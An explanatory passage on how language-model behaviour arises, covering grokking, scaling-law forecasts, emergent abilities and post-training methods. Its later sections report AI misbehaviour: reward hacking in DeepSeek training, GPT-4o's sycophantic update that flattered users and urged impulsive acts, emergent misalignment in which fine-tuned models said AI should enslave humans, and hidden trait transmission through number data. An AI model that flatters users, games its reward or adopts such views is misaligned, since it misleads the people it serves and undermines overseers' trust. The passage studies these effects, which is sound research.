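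3. The output vectors give each candidate c the score cos(a + b − c). The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 3 o'clock and −1 for 8 o'clock.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbouring candidates would get almost the same score. The network instead added the scores from five versions of the circle, on which the numbers go round 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times. If the five scores have equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and the numbers on either side of it get about −2.

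Removing these five frequencies left the network no better than guessing, while removing the other 95 per cent slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the network's scores with a sum of five cosines. The sum explained 95 per cent of the variation in the scores and had a lower loss on new pairs than the network did. A formula with five fitted coefficients can therefore replace more than 200,000 parameters. This meets the requirement of Krakauer and colleagues better than anything in the larger models, and it also satisfies their condition about novel bases.

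This case calls for a wider definition of "selected", one that covers everything the update rule favours, including small parameters. The network already predicted its training pairs almost perfectly from memory, so its loss could hardly fall further. Grokking didn't occur without weight decay or a similar constraint, and weight decay finally removed the memorised answers. The method can also vary, as with the shuffling task described earlier. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which other training settings led to different mechanisms.

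| Finding | Planned by developers? | Selected or by-product? | Emergent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme word active at the line break (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Mechanism: no sign of it | Probably selected | Not explicitly trained; partial higher-level description |
| Unused rhyme information at the line break (Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B) | No sign of it | Possibly a by-product | Not explicitly trained |
| Parallel routes for addition (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Correct sums probably; routes no | Probably selected | Routes not explicitly trained; partial higher-level description |
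| False account of carrying the 1 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Almost certainly not | Explanation probably selected; its falsity a by-product | Not explicitly trained |
| Trigonometric addition (small transformer) | Correct sums yes; trigonometry no | Selected | Clear higher-level description |

None of these results shows whether researchers could have predicted the behaviour from smaller models. Ma and Rui suggest that the use of rhyme information at the line break emerges with scale, but one model out of more than ten is too few to establish a trend.

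### The same parameters with two histories

Suppose an engineer who knows trigonometry writes a network for the same additions, and the file is identical to the one Nanda and colleagues trained. Only the exact match is far-fetched, since GPT-6 Astra has written small working networks directly. If run with the same code and arithmetic, the two files give the same answers and respond in the same way when someone removes a frequency.

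Yet the engineer planned the trigonometry in one network and used no training, whereas training selected it in the other without anyone having planned it. The engineer's cosines still have a function by Wright's definition, because the engineer put them there for what they do. "Planned", "selected" and "by-product" thus describe how a network came about, so nobody can tell whether they apply by examining the file alone.

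The senses of "emergent" divide in the same way. Whether anyone trained for an ability depends on the model's history, and whether the ability could have been predicted from smaller models depends on those models. Only the third sense, that a higher-level description fits the network, depends on the file alone. Krakauer and colleagues note that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because their makers aimed at the result. But in this last sense the word should apply to both networks or neither, because the five cosines fit both equally well.

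The two networks would have acquired the same small flaw in different ways. The trained network's input vectors contain six frequencies, but later parts of the network make significant use of only five. The sixth is probably left over from training. The engineer would have had to add it on purpose to match the file, so the useless component would be planned in the engineer's network.

If a random number generator produced the same file by chance, nothing in it would be planned or selected, so on Millikan's account its parts would have no proper functions, even though the model would still add correctly. *Functional Analysis* (Robert Cummins, 1975) defines a part's function as what it contributes to an ability of the whole system, whatever the part's origin. By this definition, the parts of the randomly generated model would still have functions. Researchers who disable an attention head and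 watch what fails are studying function in Cummins's sense. They need records of the training run, or new runs with something changed, to find out why the head is there.

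## What developers can predict before a training run

Comparing developers' forecasts with the finished model is one way to measure how far they planned it. If a team writes down a number before training and the model matches it, the team foresaw that outcome, whether or not it was aiming for it. The comparison also tests the claim that some abilities are emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them from smaller models.

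Developers also need forecasts to choose the size of the network and the amount of text before a full-size run.

### A formula for the loss

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that estimates the loss for runs of other sizes. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known one to more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters:

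L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited training. Both terms shrink more and more slowly as N and D grow. If a is 0.35, doubling N reduces A/Nᵃ by about a fifth.

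DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models are a useful example because training them took about the same amount of computation. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, since each parameter needs about two operations per token in the forward pass and four in backpropagation. The table uses the corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024): E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

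| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Extra loss from limited training | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but a lower predicted loss. With a fixed amount of computation, 1 per cent more parameters means about 1 per cent less text. The loss is lowest where the gain from one cancels the cost of the other, which happens when

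a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

For Chinchilla, the two sides are 0.0283 and 0.0275, so its split is close to the best one. For Gopher, they are 0.0175 and 0.0483, so a smaller network trained on more text would have done better.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives how the best number of tokens per parameter changes with the amount of computation, C:

D/N = K × C^((a − b)/(a + b))

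K is another constant. If a and b are almost equal, the exponent is close to zero and the best ratio hardly changes, so Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and text in equal proportion. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that developers with ten times the computation should use a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they would have with their own schedules.

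The constants that Hoffmann's team published were also wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also inflated the last term by about 13 per cent for a typical run. The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is the ratio the team had used to train Chinchilla.

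Small errors in the exponents matter more the further someone extrapolates. A thousandfold increase in computation raises the best ratio by 82 per cent with the original exponents but lowers it by 16 per cent with the corrected ones, and the remaining uncertainty means the true change could be zero. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reread the same chart and found a margin of error more than forty times as wide as the published one, but confirmed that parameters and text should grow together.

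A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for lowering the loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run train it on far more tokens. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on about 170 per parameter.

### Forecasting GPT-4

Predicting a new training run is harder than fitting a formula to finished ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own program code, which wasn't in the training text. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same methods, using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted a formula to their losses with computation as its only variable. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results.

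OpenAI reports that the forecast was very accurate. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because the company didn't disclose the model's size or the amount of computation used. Still, extrapolating over a factor of 10,000 is a demanding test, and the reported result is good evidence that developers can predict the loss of a large run if the recipe stays the same.

The open recipes of 2025 and 2026 described earlier use forecasts mainly to choose between options, such as different mixes of text. These forecasts must rank the options correctly, but they can be wrong about the final score. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, for example, the ranking held across model sizes, with a best batch size of about 64 for models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

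### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.026 below Gopher's, but on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including econometrics, where it scored 38.6 per cent against Gopher's 43.0 per cent. Developers could not have predicted the size of the average gain, or the subjects in which scores would be lower, from the loss formula alone.

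In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They conclude that nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. That follows only if the smaller models also show no measurable progress towards the ability.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo challenged this premise in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if all five are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per token raised to the fifth power.

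| Accuracy per token | Average number of tokens right | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 0.77 |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last stays near zero at first and then rises sharply. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With 20 tokens, an accuracy of 0.8 per token gives a score of 0.01, and 0.95 gives 0.36. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers rescored addition problems with partial credit, they found that larger models got steadily closer to the right sequence of digits.

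The jump is real for someone who needs a correct sum, because a total with one wrong digit is useless. But if scoring explains the whole jump, a developer can forecast it by extrapolating the accuracy per token and raising it to the fifth power.

OpenAI's other forecast for GPT-4 worked in a similar way, using HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell smoothly as computation grew. If, hypothetically, this quantity halved with every tenfold increase in computation, a pass rate of 10 per cent would rise to 32, 56 and then 75 per cent over three such increases.

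OpenAI recorded its forecasts before training ended, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. The method can only be used for problems that the smaller models solve at least occasionally. OpenAI also reported a trend that reversed. On a task about judging whether a bet was worth taking, whatever its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4, which did well.

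### Jumps at a threshold of loss

Other researchers think that some jumps remain when the scoring method changes. Berti and colleagues cite tasks such as modular arithmetic and translating words into phonetic symbols. The most detailed evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared each model's scores on 12 tasks with its pretraining loss.

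Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of school mathematics, scores stayed at the level of guessing and began to rise only once the loss had fallen to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the exam questions using the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. This probability also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, another gradual measure, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, so lower is better. It improved before the loss reached the threshold.

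However, a model's Brier score can improve without the model getting any better at picking correct answers. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.7 on every question and each of the other three options 0.1, while the correct answers are spread evenly across the four options. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it learns only to give each option 0.25, the score falls to 0.75, although the model still does no better than chance. Du and colleagues are therefore right not to treat an early improvement in this measure as a sign of the ability.

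Their results weaken the claim that scoring explains every jump, but they don't show that the jumps are unpredictable. If a developer knows that an ability appears at a loss of 2.2, a scaling law can estimate how large a training run must be to reach that loss. That threshold applies only to one corpus and tokenizer, and someone has to train a model past it to discover it, so the threshold for an ability that no model yet has is unknown.

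Part of the threshold on exam questions may also come from learning the format, since a model scores nothing unless it answers with one of the offered letters. Havlík describes a broader version of this view, in which supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. This may explain what changes inside a model, but developers would still need to predict when the combination becomes good enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and can't yet tell whether new forecasting methods will help.

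### Different results from one recipe

The forecasts so far assume that a recipe leads to one result, but training also depends on a random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the text. To measure the seed's effect, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia models trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters.

Average scores hardly depended on the seed. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both with the largest model, and their loss spiked suddenly during training. Individual answers varied much more between runs. Agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four options, this means that two runs choose the same option about 63 per cent of the time, if each run spreads its choices evenly across the options.

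So a developer could have predicted how many questions one of these models would get right, but not which ones. Repeated runs of a larger model may agree more often, because small models have to guess on many questions and their guesses differ between runs. Few teams can afford to train a large model several times to check. van der Wal and colleagues mention one group that trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model ten times, but it didn't publish the intermediate checkpoints.

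The random seed sometimes determines whether a model acquires an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size.

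This could produce sudden jumps in ordinary research, where a team trains one model of each size. Suppose the chance of gaining an ability is 20 per cent for a small model, 50 for a medium one and 80 for a large one. The team then has a 32 per cent chance of seeing the ability appear at the medium size and remain at the large one, and the same chance of seeing it only at the large size. Two teams with the same recipe could report jumps at different sizes, though the underlying chances change smoothly.

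To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The two groups remained. Models also needed a minimum size to succeed. One-layer models never managed the longer sums, but some three-layer models did, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Pretraining a large model repeatedly would have cost too much, so the team took Qwen2.5 models, replaced their last attention layer and output vectors with random numbers, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, the 80 runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into one group that never learned to answer in the right format and another that scored at least as well as guessing. All the runs of a model three times as large scored around as well as guessing or better.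 The training loss did not show this split, so a developer could not have used it to tell which group a run belonged to.

In another experiment, transformers learned to turn English statements into questions. Their training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and a wrong one, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The dog that has barked is sleeping", the correct rule produces a question that begins with "Is", and the wrong rule produces one that begins with "Has". The six-layer models all trained on the same mix of text and differed only in their random seeds, yet most scored 100 per cent on such sentences and some scored zero.

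These experiments used small or partly reset models and deliberately tested them on examples that differed from the training data. Broad pretraining may give a large model so many examples of a common skill that it learns the skill with nearly any random seed. The result probably matters most for abilities that are rare in the training text or barely within the model's capacity.

### How often task scores follow a trend

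In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a simple curve as the loss fell. Only 18 tasks (39 per cent) did. On the others, scores jumped, got worse, rose and fell, varied too much or showed no trend.

The figure describes one study's models and tests, so it isn't an estimate of how many abilities are unpredictable in principle. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second study. Commonsense QA had an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of losses.

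The choice of text for measuring the loss also matters. For questions about a conversation, one training corpus looked better when the researchers measured the loss on web text, and another when they measured it on program code. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that the loss tracks ability across different network designs and even tokenizers, as long as the pretraining text stays the same. But even when two models with equal losses have equal scores, developers may not know what the score will be at a lower loss. The irregular trends that Lourie and colleagues found are an example of this problem, since many occurred with the text held constant.

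Researchers have several ways to improve the forecasts:

- They can predict an average over many tasks, which *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* describes as easier than predicting single scores. It also recommends measuring how well a model predicts the text of the correct answer, because this changes more smoothly than the number of correct answers.
- They can work in two steps, from computation to the loss on a task's answers and from there to accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that this requires a fixed set of possible answers, which an open-ended request doesn't have.
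- They can fine-tune small models on a task. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which this made abilities appear at smaller sizes, so it may give early warning of what a larger model will do without such training.
- They can give the forecasting to a language model. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compares language models with simpler methods, such as fitting a power law to the early part of a run.

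All of these methods still require developers to choose a task first. The table sorts the outcomes of a run by how much developers can predict about them.

| Outcome | What developers can foresee |
|---|---|
| Final loss on familiar kinds of text | A close estimate, if smaller runs used the same recipe |
| Average score on many established tests | Often a fair estimate |
| Score on one test | An estimate for some tests, after checking that smaller models follow a trend |
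| Individual answers, or an ability that only some seeds acquire | At best a probability |
| An ability with no trace in smaller models, or one that nobody thought to test | Nothing specific |

For the largest models, developers mostly cannot estimate even the probabilities in the fourth row, because doing so would take many full-size runs. A developer who trains one such model sees only one outcome and has to infer from smaller models how different it might have been.

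## Training towards chosen behaviour, and its side effects

Forecasts from smaller models only let developers estimate how a large model will behave. In post-training, they try to change that behaviour. This is the stage where they come closest to planning it, but the training can also change behaviour they didn't mean to change.

### Training on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning, uses the same loss as pretraining but usually computes it only on the tokens of the example answer. Gradient descent makes those tokens more probable after the example request and, if training goes well, makes similar answers more probable after similar requests. OpenAI's outline of its method, which Willison (2025) quotes, starts with supervised fine-tuning of a base model on a broad set of ideal responses.

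The method requires someone to produce good answers first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that answers written by people make poor examples of reasoning because they often leave out the steps of checking and reconsidering.

### Training on scored answers

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, and the model itself supplies the answers. DeepSeek's version is called group relative policy optimisation:

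1. The model generates several answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward.
3. The program compares each reward with the group's average.
4. An update makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

The third step computes a number called the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

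Suppose a model is asked how many minutes there are in a week. As in DeepSeek's training, its answer gets one point for being correct and one for following the required format, which separates the reasoning from the final answer.

| Answer | Correct | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,080 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 1,440 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,800 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,008, in the wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

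The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The update uses nearly the same slopes as pretraining, where the slope for a token's score was pᵢ − yᵢ, with yᵢ equal to 1 for the token that came next. The update multiplies that difference by Aᵢ and uses the model's own token in place of the true one. If the model gave a token in the first answer a probability of 0.6, its slope is 1.41 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.57, so gradient descent raises its score. A token with the same probability in the last answer has a slope of +0.57, so its score falls. The two middle answers are wrong, but they don't affect the update because they are average for this group.

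All tokens in an answer receive the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a pointless remark, the update makes the remark more probable along with the useful steps. Over many answers these effects mostly cancel out, unless the remark tends to appear in answers that score well.

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens with questions the model always or never gets right.

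Two safeguards limit how much the updates change the model. One stops rewarding increases in an answer's probability beyond a set factor. The other penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 updates. DeepSeek scored 16 answers to each of 32 questions per update, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates.

### From written aims to scores

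Developers write documents describing aims that a program can't check the way it checks a sum, such as honesty and kindness. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, for instance when a user's instructions conflict with those of the company running the service.

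Anthropic's Constitutional AI method from 2022 is one way to turn a document into training material. A model drafts an answer, then criticises and rewrites it in light of a written principle, and the rewritten versions serve as example answers. For reinforcement learning, a language model reads a principle and two answers and picks the answer that fits the principle better. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and can then score any number of new answers. Anthropic says that Claude uses the 2026 constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses. According to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy of a company statement, OpenAI teaches its models to apply its principles partly through users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

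A common loss for a reward model is

L = −log(1 / (1 + exp(b − a)))

Here a is its score for the preferred answer and b is its score for the other one. If the first answer scores 1 and the second scores 0, the loss is 0.31 if the judge preferred the first and 1.31 if the judge preferred the second. Training therefore raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, whatever the judge's reason was.

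To train a reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had one of its own models judge each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also matched the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to favour long ones. This left 66,000 pairs. For safety, it trained another reward model on 106,000 requests whose answers were labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines.

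When DeepSeek trained too long on the helpfulness score, the score kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the developers wanted. DeepSeek limited it by using such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage. A written principle can affect the parameters only through the texts and scores that someone derives from it, so the model also trains towards any mistakes made in deriving them.

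### Reasoning that grew under a reward for correct answers

DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, without example answers. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe prompting a base model to reason before answering and rewarding it only for correct answers and the right format. They suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover.

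On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. The answers also grew much longer, with more checks of earlier steps and more attempts at other approaches. The number of words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after 8,000.

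Guo and colleagues go too far in attributing the longer reasoning entirely to the model's own adaptation. At update 8,200 they doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that accuracy and length both jumped as a result. The late rise in the model's use of "wait" came at about the same time. But reasoning had already been getting longer for thousands of updates, and nobody had rewarded length or self-checking directly, so the reward for correct answers probably did select for both.

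R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single answer. DeepSeek thinks this may be because the base model's training text was mostly in those two languages. DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered programming scores. The mixing looks like a by-product, though the small drop in programming scores suggests it may have helped a little.

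For R1, the model meant for the public, DeepSeek started again from the base model and first trained it on a few thousand example answers in a conversational style. This version followed instructions much better than R1-Zero (72 per cent against 47 on one benchmark) but solved fewer AIME problems (59 per cent against 78). Further reinforcement learning raised the AIME score to 74 per cent, and the finished R1 reached 80. The developers could steer the model towards readable answers and recover its AIME performance, but this took several more stages of training.

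### Whether the training added an ability

The base model's pretraining text probably included many examples of self-checking. DeepSeek says the text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. It describes reinforcement learning as selecting good solutions from those the base model can already generate. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

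*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites two studies that found backtracking and checking in base models, and a third that concluded reasoning models mainly learn when to use these behaviours. It also cites work in which starting the answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. A short cue can't teach a model mathematics, so those models must have had much of the ability before reinforcement learning.

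Training can give a model new abilities or make it use existing ones more often. To tell these apart, researchers give models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5 per cent of attempts and a second in 1 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 80 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved.

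| | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 81 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40 | 50 |

A 2025 study found that reinforcement learning often made models more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, which helps someone who asks only once, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). But it often didn't widen the range of problems they could solve in many attempts, and sometimes it narrowed that range. This happens, according to the paper, because problems on which every attempt fails give no training signal, even though they most need a new approach. According to its title, a curriculum, meaning a planned order of training problems, can overcome this limit.

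*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simpler problems can build abilities that the base model lacked. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 30 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem about 6 times in a million, so thousands of attempts would probably all fail. Training on easier problems could raise the success rate on each step to 95 per cent, and the model would then solve the whole problem about 60 per cent of the time.

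*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides may be right about different periods of training. At first, updates concentrate probability on approaches that already work, which can make rarer ones even less likely. With longer training, updates may shift probability towards approaches that were unlikely at the start but have more potential.

The dispute is partly about the meaning of "new". A base model gives almost every text some probability, so in a strict sense training can only make existing outputs more likely. But if a model solves a problem 6 times in a million attempts, someone who asks it even a thousand times would reasonably say it can't solve the problem. R1-Zero's rise on AIME doesn't settle the dispute, because the score measures single attempts and was already 15.6 per cent at the start of training.

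### An update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update unintentionally made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In a hypothetical case, a user describes a bad business plan, and the model generates a candid answer and a flattering one. The main reward scores them 0.8 and 0.5, while the reward from user ratings scores them 0.4 and 0.9. Training on the main reward alone makes the candid answer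 more probable, because it scores above the average of the two answers. If the two rewards count equally, the combined scores are 0.6 and 0.7, and training makes the flattering answer more probable instead.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers, who had been asked to look at tone and style but not flattery, found the model slightly "off". The company's standard tests didn't catch the problem, and users in trials responded well to the update. The trials could hardly serve as an independent check because, like the new reward, they relied on users' immediate reactions.

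If OpenAI's account is right, training selected the flattery because it raised the reward, but nobody planned it. OpenAI didn't publish a controlled experiment, and the same update included other changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the new reward contributed.

### A reward for playful language

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI investigated its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The habit seemed harmless at first, but GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often.

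The first clue was the "Nerdy" personality, an option whose instructions asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

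OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the context. But during training, mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. The model uses the same parameters in both cases, and the update rule doesn't confine a change to one kind of context. Later training added to the effect. OpenAI used some of the models' outputs as example answers, and it found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

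In Nerdy answers, training selected for goblins because answers containing them tended to get a higher reward. In other answers, goblins began as a by-product, because no reward had favoured them there. Once the example answers contained goblins, producing them lowered the loss, so training selected for them there too.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option. For its programming tool Codex, the company resorted to adding an instruction to the context not to mention the creatures.

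### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In these two cases, a reward favoured the unwanted behaviour itself. A team led by Jan Betley found in 2025 that training a model on one kind of harmful answer can also affect its answers on subjects absent from the training data. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and later work on it. The team trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without any comment or warning.

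The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as intended. The team then asked it eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave what they call misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time. In some, it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and in others it offered violent advice or praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50 per cent with GPT-4.1, a newer model, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

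They used GPT-4o to judge the answers and discarded incoherent ones, so the effect isn't just a sign of a broken model. They also compared it with other kinds of training:

- Training on secure code did not have a similar effect.
- Training a model to comply with harmful requests made it comply, but didn't produce the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code model usually still refused such requests.
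- Training on the same insecure code had no similar effect when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching purposes.

The last comparison is the most informative, because the code was the same and only the requests differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the intention each answer implied. A malicious assistant would give flawed code to someone who wants working code, but giving it to a teacher who asked for it is helpful.

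Studies of models' internals support this. Betley and colleagues cite one that found a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, which then becomes active on unrelated questions. If pretraining has already formed such a feature, gradient descent would tend to strengthen it, because doing so makes insecure code more probable in all 6,000 examples and the slopes from those examples add up. If the user has asked for the flaws, a helpful assistant would write the same code, so strengthening the feature does little to make that code more probable.

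*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that the narrow training wears away the model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found the effect in a base model that had no safety training. That result is less clear-cut than their main one, because the base model answered every question with code. The team therefore had to set the questions inside a web application, where harmful answers are hard to tell apart from insecure code. For example, one answer was a line of code that displays the message "join my cult".

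In terms of the training objective, the insecure code was planned and the broad misalignment was a by-product. Praising Nazis did not lower the loss, because the training data contained nothing like it. If the persona explanation is right, training selected the feature behind this praise because that feature lowered the loss on the insecure code.

### A preference passed on through numbers

OpenAI could search its training data for goblins, but a trait can also pass between models in data where no one can see it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything except numbers and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the results. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal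 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

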